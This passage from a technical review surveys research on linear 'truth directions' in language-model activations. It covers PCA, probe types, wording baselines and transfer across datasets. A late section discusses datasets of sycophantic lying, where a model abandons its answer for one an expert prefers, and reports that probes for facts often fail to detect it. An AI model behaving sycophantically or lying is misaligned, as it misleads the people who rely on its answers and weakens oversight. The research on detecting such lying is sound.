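Whether truth is more prominent at the full stop or at the answer word depends on the design. Marks and Tegmark found that single statements separate more cleanly by truth at the full stop. In Schouten and Bloem's pair differences, truth ranks higher at the answer word, probably because of the subtraction. Removing the mean deletes the effect of a fixed pair of answer words, and when the answer words vary, they differ in many directions, so no single direction need outrank truth. With single statements, nothing similar keeps differences between answer words from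 outranking truth.

The full stop isn't always the right place to read activations either. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between true and false statements to see which positions affected the model's true-or-false output. In LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, the full stop carried information about the whole statement. In LLaMA-2-70B, it did so for the cities dataset but not for sp_en_trans.

### The first component in newer models

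*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports 2026 experiments on 14 models with roughly half a billion to three billion parameters. The experiments used 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual claims such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish", and read each model's activations at the full stop. The first principal component of the pair differences had an AUROC between 0.616 (OLMo-2-1B) and 0.876 (the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b), while linear probes trained on labels reached 0.644 to 0.903. The gap between the two ranged from 0.007 to 0.150, so the first component captured nearly everything a linear probe could read in some models but missed a good deal in others.

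The second component added almost nothing. In layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using it alongside the first moved the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact, and from 0.938 to 0.931 on 45 pairs about well-known facts. PC2 therefore did not hold the truth signal that it held for cities in Llama-2-7B. But the study used the layer of each model where the first component best separated true from false, which favours a high rank for truth. Results at other layers could be closer to the three failures above.

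The first component tracks truth much less well when datasets are mixed. When the study combined CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC in the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.638, while the labelled probe reached 0.841. The first component of a mixture can also reflect only one of the categories in it. In a pool of eight categories of fact, written without the full stop, the first component in a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the truth axis for one category, the continent a place is in. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* concludes that the pooled direction follows whichever category contributes the largest and most coherent differences. Mixing affirmative with negated statements has an even stronger effect, making polarity the first component.

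### Single statements

PCA of single statements is a harder test than PCA of pair differences because variation in topic, wording and length remains in the data. Marks and Tegmark ran it on LLaMA-2-13B, using layer 15 activations at the full stop, and on LLaMA-2-70B, subtracting only each dataset's average activation. On their curated datasets, the top two components separated true statements from false ones, so truth can rank first or second without pairing.

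Truth ranked among the top components under very favourable conditions, because every dataset had one template and one topic. Small changes to the data can upset this result. In the number comparisons, number size dominates the top components once small numbers are included, because LLaMA-13B represents the gap between one and ten as considerably larger than the gap between fifty and sixty. Even when the numbers were restricted to those above fifty, LLaMA-2-7B's activations clustered by surface details, such as whether the statement contained "eighty", rather than by truth.

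*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found the same dependence on the dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the cities statements, true and false began to separate in the top two components at around layer 8, were almost linearly separable by layer 14, and stayed apart up to layer 32. For open-domain claims, which follow no template, the separation in the top two components collapsed. The paper attributes this to the two components keeping only the directions of greatest overall variance, which in longer sentences mostly reflect vocabulary and syntax.

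A truth direction can evidently be present in a varied dataset without being one of that dataset's top principal components. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark projected other datasets onto the first principal component of the cities dataset, and it separated true from false statements in several of them, including varied ones they hadn't curated. The collapsed plot comes from a different model, so this result suggests why that plot collapsed but doesn't prove it.

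### Published variance shares

Truth's rank among the components does not show how much of the variance it accounts for, and very few published figures do. The studies described so far in this section report accuracies, plots or eigenvalues, but not truth's share of the total variance. Poulis and colleagues report such figures in an appendix, for the final token at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of nine tasks, they measured what percentage of the variance in activations for single statements lay along the direction of a probe trained with labels. They then removed that direction and measured the share along the largest remaining direction.

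| Task | Example | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and… | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.28% | 11.63% |
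| counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris… | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| counting for two countries over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece:… | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.01% | 32.56% |
| two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.49% | 28.17% |
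| mean | | 7.51% | 26.88% |

The truth direction has more variance than every direction orthogonal to it on only two of the nine tasks, the negated facts and the joined facts. On those two, the first principal component (PC1) must lie within 45 degrees of the truth direction, because otherwise it would be closer to an orthogonal direction with less variance. On the plain cities statements, another direction has more variance than truth, so the truth direction is not PC1 even in this narrow dataset. It is far from being PC1 on the arithmetic and the longer counting tasks.

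In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds 0.024 per cent of the variance on average, and the truth direction for plain cities statements holds about 700 times that. A direction with a small share of the variance can still separate true from false statements well. When counting over two cities, the truth direction has barely 3 per cent of the variance, yet probes for this task reached an AUROC of about 1. The variance shares for two and three arithmetic operations tell us much less about truth, because true and false statements overlap heavily even along the probe's own direction, and most of the variance along that direction has little to do with truth.

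These nine figures describe one layer of one instruction-tuned model, and Poulis and colleagues give no equivalent for the three other models they tested. The figures also describe single statements, whereas the top-component method depends on truth's share of the variance of pair differences, which none of these studies reports.

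## How well labelled probes separate true from false

Separability does not depend on scale, so a labelled probe can score highly even where truth is not prominent. Poulis and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.82 for counting over five cities, although the truth direction held only about 1 per cent of the variance (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 25, final token).

### Why a probe can ignore variance

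Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the reason for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to a target by least squares. If the activations are written in terms of their principal components, each component gets the weight

covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

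Suppose a probe is trained without a penalty to predict a truth label of ±1. One component has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 1 with the label, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.05. Their weights are 0.01 and 5. Since their standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, they typically move the probe's score by 0.1 and 0.5. The second component has five times the effect with a ten-thousandth of the variance, because the size of the effect depends only on how closely a component correlates with the label. PCA would rank the first component higher because it ranks by variance.

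This also makes unpenalised probes prone to overfitting. In a finite sample, every component has some accidental covariance with the label, and dividing that covariance by a tiny variance inflates it. Emneby and colleagues showed this with birth years in Llama-2-7B, using the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and reading layer 8 at the last token of each name. They scaled the birth years to a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the mean squared error was 0.05 on the people used for fitting and 0.38 on new ones. With a large penalty, the errors were 0.27 and 0.28 respectively.

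The penalised probe accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the variation in birth years among people it was not trained on, yet the variance along its direction was only 3.83, compared with 25,570 along the first principal component. These figures don't carry over directly to truth probes, which predict truth rather than birth year and mostly use logistic rather than least-squares regression. But they show that a probe can predict well using a direction that PCA would not pick out.

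### Logistic regression and mass-mean probes

Most labelled truth probes use logistic regression. For an activation x, the probe outputs the probability

p(x) = σ(θ · x), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of −log p over true statements and −log(1 − p) over false ones. A mass-mean probe instead uses the difference between the average activations of true (μ⁺) and false (μ⁻) statements:

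θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark proposed the mass-mean probe because logistic regression can miss the direction along which the model represents truth. This happens when another feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first goes up by 1 if a statement is true and down by 1 if it is false, and another feature moves both numbers together by 2.

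| Statement | Other feature | Activation | Mass-mean score, weights (1, 0) | Regression score, weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | high | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| true | low | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| false | high | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| false | low | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the mass-mean probe recovers the truth direction exactly. But it classifies only two of the four statements correctly, with an AUROC of 0.75, because the other feature also affects the first number. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1), which are 45 degrees from the truth direction. These weights cancel the other feature and classify all four statements correctly.

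Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected mass-mean probe for new statements from the same dataset:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their own class average. Multiplying by its inverse tilts the direction away from features that vary within each class, much as regression does. They prove that the two directions coincide, given unlimited data, if true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Regularisation connects the two probes as well. In the formula of Emneby and colleagues, a very large λ makes the weights proportional to the covariances, and with a yes-or-no label that is the plain mass-mean direction.

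The choice of probe affects measurements of prominence. In the example, truth contributes 1 of the total variance of 9, or 11 per cent. The variance along the regression direction is only 0.5 (6 per cent), while the variance along the mass-mean direction is 5 (56 per cent), most of it from the other feature. Poulis and colleagues published variance shares along logistic probes, which may understate truth's contribution, although the weight decay they used in training the probes, a form of regularisation, should have limited the tilt.

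In practice the two kinds of probe usually differ less than in this example. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four probes on held-out statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the classes) were the most accurate. Mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate, and small neural networks, which are nonlinear, did worse than the best linear probes. When Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested probes on datasets not used for fitting, mass-mean probes were less accurate than logistic regression in LLaMA-2-7B but about as accurate in the 13B and 70B models. The directions found by mass-mean probes were usually better for changing the model's answers.

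### A single axis against a full probe

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a logistic probe with a label-free axis, the leading direction of the pair differences. The results below are AUROCs on held-out pairs, using Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 16 activations at the full stop.

| Dataset | Pairs | Label-free axis | Labelled probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar facts (capitals, chemical symbols, authors) | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
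| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The axis scores far above chance on the familiar facts, even allowing for the choice of the best layer. In the study, repeating the whole procedure with the labels scrambled within pairs gave an average score of 0.588.

On either single collection, the direction of greatest variance in the pair differences contains most of the information a linear probe can extract. On the mixture, that direction does much worse, but the labelled probe scores almost as well as it does on CounterFact alone.

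The study plausibly attributes the large gap to the variety of the material. However, the axis scored only 0.656 on TruthfulQA, and the comparison includes no probe score for that dataset alone, so part of the gap could come from TruthfulQA itself rather than from the variety.

The study also treats the gap as a measure of how many dimensions truth occupies, on the grounds that a full probe can combine directions. But a linear probe's weighted sum is a single direction, so a gap shows that the best direction for reading truth differs from the direction of greatest variance, not that truth needs more than one dimension. The two directions could also differ because regression tilted the probe to cancel another feature. Running a mass-mean probe on the same pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

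### Is truth more concentrated where the model knows the facts?

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* proposes that truth lies mostly along one direction when the model has learned the facts, and spreads across more directions when it hasn't. To test this, the paper defines the know-rate, the share of facts a model can produce itself. The model continues 200 CounterFact prompts by up to eight tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and a fact counts as known if the right answer appears. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 64 of the 200, a know-rate of 32 per cent. This is a lower bound, because a model may have learned a fact and still continue the prompt differently.

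The gap between the axis and the probe is smaller on familiar facts than on CounterFact, as the proposal predicts, but only by 0.011. The study's estimated sampling error is 0.022 for 250 pairs, and there are only 45 familiar facts. Scores near the top of the scale also leave less room for a gap. The comparison reverses when measured by errors. On familiar facts, true statements score below false ones 5.6 times as often on the axis as on the probe, compared with 1.4 times as often on CounterFact.

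A better test compares models on the same facts. The study did this for 14 models and concluded that, within each family, the gap shrinks as the know-rate rises. The table shows the four families with more than one model, with each model probed at its best layer and at the full stop.

| Model | Facts produced (of 200) | Label-free axis | Labelled probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
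| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Granite-1B | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
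| Granite-3B | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

Only the two Llama models fit the rule cleanly. Among the Qwen models, the gap rises slightly before it falls, and it is slightly larger in the Granite model that knows more. The two Gemma models know almost the same number of facts, but the gap is 0.098 in the pretrained model and 0.007 in the instruction-tuned one, so something other than knowledge must affect it. Across all 14 models, the correlation between know-rate and gap is about −0.07, although this comparison is rough because model families complete sentences differently.

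The table better supports the simpler claim that truth is easier to read where the model knows more. The labelled probe's score rises with every increase in know-rate among the five Qwen models, and also in the Llama and Granite pairs. Gemma is the exception, by less than 0.01.

These results come from a single study of small models by an independent researcher, Francesco Vicidomini. The claim about concentration needs a test on larger models, preferably one that separates known from unknown facts within the same model.

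### One truth direction or many

A labelled probe returns one direction, but other directions may separate the statements almost as well. Experiments from 2023 searched for them by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. They used the last encoder layer of UnifiedQA and the last layer of GPT-J, read at the final token, and only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. On UnifiedQA, with all of these datasets pooled, accuracy was 92 per cent for the first direction and 91 per cent for the second, and it was only slightly lower by the twentieth. (Random directions already averaged 75 per cent on some of the easier datasets.)

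In the same experiments, removing the difference-of-means (mass-mean) direction from every activation reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50 per cent.

These results are compatible, even though the repeated searches found at least 20 truth directions and the removal seems to imply that there is only one. Suppose that every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1), with 20 entries, and every false statement has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each of the 20 axes classifies perfectly, and deleting one leaves 19 that still do. The difference of means runs along the diagonal, and removing it leaves only zeros. All of the variance lies along that diagonal, so truth is as prominent as it can be in this example, even though 20 separate probes can find it.

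One objection raised in discussion of these experiments was that the 20 directions might all sort the statements in the same way. A great many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a space of thousands of dimensions, so finding 20 of them is weak evidence of how many truth features the model has. The experiments did not examine whether the directions make different mistakes, which one would need to know to count the features.

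Another objection was that the removal result might come from linear algebra rather than from language models. A commenter generated artificial data in which two independent dimensions each predicted the label, and removing the difference of means left no decent linear classifier there either.

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting concepts from representations, largely supports this objection. If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Removing the component along μ⁺ − μ⁻ always makes the averages equal, so a logistic probe trained on the data used to compute those averages can then do no better than a constant guess in terms of loss, however many signals the data originally contained.

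The theorem doesn't cover every measure of performance, though. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the two groups have equal averages. The same is true of accuracy. If four true statements score −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four false ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but a cut at −0.5 sorts seven of the eight correctly. The fall to 50 per cent in 2023 was therefore not guaranteed. It suggests that outliers of this kind were not masking much separation between true and false statements in those activations, but it doesn't show that the model has only one truth feature.

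*From Directions to Cones* (2025) proposes a cone instead of a single direction to represent truth. The cone consists of several directions at right angles to one another and all their combinations with non-negative weights. Each of these should strengthen the model's tendency to treat a statement as true. The labels are the model's own yes-or-no answers, so the cone describes what the model asserts, which may differ from what is true.

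### How much the wording gives away

A labelled probe can also succeed without using the model's knowledge, if the words of a statement reveal its label. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures this with a floor, the accuracy of a classifier given only the text and no language model. For the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, the classifier learned from the same kind of labels as a probe, using counts of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, weighted by how distinctive they are. Chance accuracy is about 0.50 throughout.

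| Dataset | Wording-only accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| larger_than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| smaller_than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| assorted common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| two cities statements joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| two cities statements joined by "or" | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| claims about companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |
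| sp_en_trans, negated | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| neg_cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |

When a labelled probe is trained and tested on the same dataset of number comparisons, its accuracy is almost worthless as evidence that the model represents truth. In larger_than, a classifier can learn from the labels that statements starting with "ninety" or ending in "than fifty-one" are usually true, and adding up a few such cues is enough to classify nearly every statement correctly. Even a perfect probe would beat a classifier that uses only these cues by just one to three percentage points. The model may still represent truth in these statements, but a high score can't establish that.

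In cities, neg_cities and CounterFact, a statement's wording reveals almost nothing about whether it is true, so an accurate probe must draw on something the model has learned about the world. Wording reveals an intermediate amount in the common claims. The floor for sp_en_trans, meaning the accuracy a text classifier gets from wording alone, is uncertain because its interval is wide. Garg notes that all of these floors are low estimates, since a better text classifier could raise them. Wording cues rarely carry over from one dataset to another, so testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on is a stricter test.

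## Whether a truth direction carries over to other datasets

Good transfer is stronger evidence for a truth direction than accuracy on one dataset, because wording cues rarely carry over. Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the probe may have missed a direction that the datasets do share.

### How a probe can miss a shared direction

Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. In dataset A, the first number is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the second is +3 for true and −3 for false, and the third is always 0. The mass-mean direction for A is then proportional to (1, 3, 0). In dataset B, the first number is the same as in A, and the third is +3 or −3 depending on truth. The first number alone would perfectly separate true from false statements in both datasets. But the mass-mean probe trained on A gives the second number three times as much weight as the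 first, so its success on B depends on how the second number varies there.

| Second number in dataset B | A's probe on true statements | A's probe on false statements | AUROC on B | Cosine similarity of A's and B's probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| +1 or −1, unrelated to truth | 4 or −2 | 2 or −4 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| −1 if true, +1 if false | −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.19 |

Transfer can be perfect, mediocre or completely inverted, although the same shared direction exists in all three cases. The cosine similarity is a poor guide too, and is 0.10 in the first two rows, because it compares the probes' weights and ignores how the activations vary.

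### Early successes and their floors

The 2022 paper that introduced CCS fitted the method on each of its ten datasets and tested it on the others, using last-layer activations at the final token. When fitted on Amazon reviews, CCS averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than the 71.2 per cent it averaged when fitted and tested on the same dataset. However, the evaluation kept whichever of the direction's two orientations scored better on each test set, so a direction that reversed on the new dataset would have counted as a success.

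Marks and Tegmark (2023) provided stronger evidence. They fitted probes on larger_than and smaller_than together and tested them on the Spanish translations, which share neither topic nor template with the number comparisons. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, accuracy exceeded 95 per cent with logistic regression, mass-mean probes and CCS alike. (For the 13B model, they read layer 15 at the full stop.)

To check how much of this the wording could explain, Garg (2026) trained a text-only classifier on the same source datasets and applied it unchanged to the target. The probe accuracies below are the published values for mass-mean probes.

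| Fitted on | Tested on | Text-only floor | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than and smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities and neg_cities | sp_en_trans, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording learned on the source dataset doesn't help predict truth on the target, yet the probes are almost perfect there. This is the best evidence so far that these models have a truth direction that is not tied to one topic. But the probes could still be picking up something other than truth or wording, such as how likely the model finds a sentence, which could also carry over between datasets.

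In the last row, the text classifier fails completely because the cues it learned from larger_than predict the wrong labels in smaller_than. The 13B probe does almost as badly, so a probe fitted on larger_than alone must have relied mostly on something other than truth, perhaps whether the bigger number comes first. Marks and Tegmark anticipated this, since a probe picks up any feature that correlates with truth in its training data. The correlation is reversed in the opposite statements, so adding them to the training data cancels the feature. Adding smaller_than improved accuracy even on datasets very different from number comparisons.

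### Fitting one probe on 41 datasets

Adding opposites cancels one kind of unwanted feature. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to cancel many at once by combining datasets, of which they collected 49 covering 17 kinds of task. They held out eight datasets from three kinds of task (closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completion) for testing, which left 41 available for fitting. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets for LLaMA-2-7B-chat at the last token.

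| Fitted on | Logistic regression | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| the same, plus other datasets of the test's kind | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| the same, plus examples from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The probe fitted on TruthfulQA alone scored 82 per cent on new TruthfulQA questions with logistic regression, but lost almost all of its advantage over chance on other datasets. Training on a wider variety of datasets recovered much of the loss. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of tasks, with no sign of a threshold at 40 datasets, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. With the same method, mass-mean probes averaged 73.9 per cent in LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 77.1 per cent in Mistral-7B.

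Examples from the test dataset greatly improved logistic regression but barely improved the mass-mean probe. A plausible explanation is that something the datasets share gives about 70 per cent accuracy, and that the rest of what logistic regression finds is specific to each dataset.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the probe's input was the joined outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) from several layers, rather than one layer's residual stream. Ordinary layer activations did at least three points worse. Second, GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many of the text-generation datasets, while the true answers came from the datasets themselves, so a probe could score well by detecting machine-written answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mass-mean probe still averaged 68 per cent on the sentence-completion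 datasets, which come with their own wrong endings.

### The claim that truth directions are orthogonal

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted logistic probes on seven question-answering and arithmetic datasets in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using activations from layer 28 (the last) at the token that ends the answer. Probes carried over among three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but did not carry over well between these and biology questions or mathematical problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal, though the similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes exceeded 0.7. Probes fitted on six datasets performed substantially worse when tested on the seventh. With the default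 threshold, they classified as correct an average of 52 per cent of the right answers and 34 per cent of the wrong ones.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found even lower similarities in five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed each direction as the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to 50 questions, taken at the final token in a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. They compared directions from ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of the MMLU exam collection, and TruthfulQA. No cosine similarity exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

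The next test used the ARC direction to choose among the answers in other datasets. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with choosing the answer that the model gives the highest probability per token.

| Tested on | Direction from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
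| MMLU chemistry | ARC | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The ARC direction mostly helps on other factual exams, but it helps far less on TruthfulQA than TruthfulQA's own direction does, and it hurts performance on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag result is weak evidence about truth, because the right answer there is the most natural continuation of a scene rather than a true statement.

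These cosines are too large to call the directions orthogonal. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so 0.3 is much more alignment than chance would produce. Noise also lowers the cosines, because some of the MMLU directions were estimated from as few as 10 to 30 examples and are therefore partly random.

A direction can transfer to another dataset even when it has a low cosine with that dataset's own direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction improved biology accuracy by 20.4 points, while the biology direction didn't improve it at all. This result, from Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments, counts against their explanation that transfers fail when the two directions are nearly orthogonal.

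A better measure takes into account how the activations vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probes with weights w_A and w_B,

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B ÷ √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the same thing as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. In the three rows of the invented example it equals 1, 0.32 and −1, which matches the order of the AUROCs.

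In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with layer 33 activations averaged over the tokens of the reply, this measure predicted AUROC on other domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In the experiments of Azizian and colleagues, the ordinary cosine's R² was only 0.35. The near-perfect fit is less remarkable than it looks, because if the test domain's own probe ranks statements almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will rank them well too. But the comparison shows that low ordinary cosines are weak evidence for separate kinds of truth.

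Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15 per cent of their numbers. This is also weak evidence, because individual axes have no special status, and when several numbers carry the same information, it is almost arbitrary which of them a sparse probe uses.

The held-out tests are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on cosines. A probe for the seventh task did worse than an unrestricted probe when it was limited to weighted combinations of the other six probes, even though the weights were fitted on the seventh task's own labels. The directions from the other tasks therefore don't fully capture whatever separates right from wrong in a given task.

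### Is the statement true, or is the model's answer right?

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Marks and Tegmark labeled whether a statement in the input is true, while Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was right, as judged by another language model.

Suppose a model has wrongly learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When asked, it answers "Sydney", and a probe for what the model has learned would score this answer as true. A probe that predicts the answer is wrong must use something else, such as signs that the model was unsure or that the question was hard. These signs could easily differ between a trivia question and a long calculation. Azizian and colleagues describe their probes as a way to estimate uncertainty. Probes for answer correctness could therefore transfer poorly between datasets even if probes for the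 truth of statements transfer well.

Questions with supplied answers fall between the two. Liu et al. and Armstrong et al. paired each question with right and wrong answers that the model being studied hadn't written, so the wrong answers may not be mistakes it would make.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes fitted on one kind of label work on the other. They fitted four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B's layer 12 activations at the final token of short affirmative and negated statements. The statements covered six topics, including animals, cities, chemical symbols and inventors. The probes carried over to MMLU questions with supplied answers, TriviaQA questions that the model had answered itself, and tasks whose answers depend on a passage in the prompt. On MMLU, they had a higher AUROC than probes fitted on MMLU itself.

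As a control, Bao and colleagues gave the same model random weights and fitted probes on the animal statements. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes alone did not create the separation. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success in their tests on statements joined by "and" or "or", so those tests are less informative.

On TriviaQA, a statement probe was tested on answers sampled from the model, 55.3 per cent of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of all answers, and 64.1 per cent of those it accepted were right. It therefore kept about 93 per cent of the right answers, but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones. This could be because many wrong answers were things the model had learned incorrectly, but a mediocre probe would produce the same pattern.

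Armstrong and colleagues had less success. They used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that the model had written to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's default answer, while always choosing a correct answer when there was one would have given 46.7 per cent. They attribute the result to format, because the ARC answers are short phrases and the model's own answers were often whole sentences. A direction can thus fail to carry over from statement truth to answer correctness simply because the texts differ in length.

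### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are right, because a model can have broad truth directions, narrow ones and many in between. They built datasets for five types of truth and two types of lying.

| Domain | What it contains |
|---|---|
| definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| logical | valid and invalid inferences, such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
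| fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| ethical | a described action, followed by a verdict on whether it is wrong |
| sycophantic lying | the model drops its original answer and adopts the one that a supposed expert prefers |
| expectation-inverted lying | a prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie |

They fitted logistic probes on each domain in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 33, and tested them on the others.

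| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| any one domain | new examples from that domain | above 0.95 |
| definitional | empirical | 0.99 |
| any of the five truth types | either type of lying | about 0.55 |
| sycophantic lying | definitional | 0.60 |
| expectation-inverted lying | the five truth types | about 0.28 |

Probes carry over well among all five truth types, which differ more in content than cities and Spanish words do. This is hard to reconcile with every domain having its own truth direction. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

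The score of 0.28 is partly a result of the labels. In the expectation-inverted data, false statements are labeled honest because the prompt asked for them. A probe that learned only factual truth from these labels would treat false statements as honest and score 0 on ordinary facts. The actual score is between 0 and chance, so the probe had learned some mixture of falsehood and compliance.

The probes for facts still failed on sycophancy when Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The sycophantic answers in this test were wrong as well as insincere, so the labels don't explain the failure. One possible reason is the format, since the replies name an option by its letter instead of stating a fact. Another is the assistant training, because transfer to sycophancy was better in the corresponding base models.

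A probe fitted on all domains worked well on every one, about as well as the best probe for each. So at least one direction separates the two classes in all of these datasets, even though probes fitted on single domains often miss it. Because the training data included the two types of lying, this direction must track something closer to honesty than to the truth of a statement.

### How broad and narrow directions can coexist

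In the invented example, the first number is the component along a broad direction, and the other two are components along narrow directions. A probe fitted on dataset A returns (1, 3, 0), which mixes the broad direction with one of the narrow ones.

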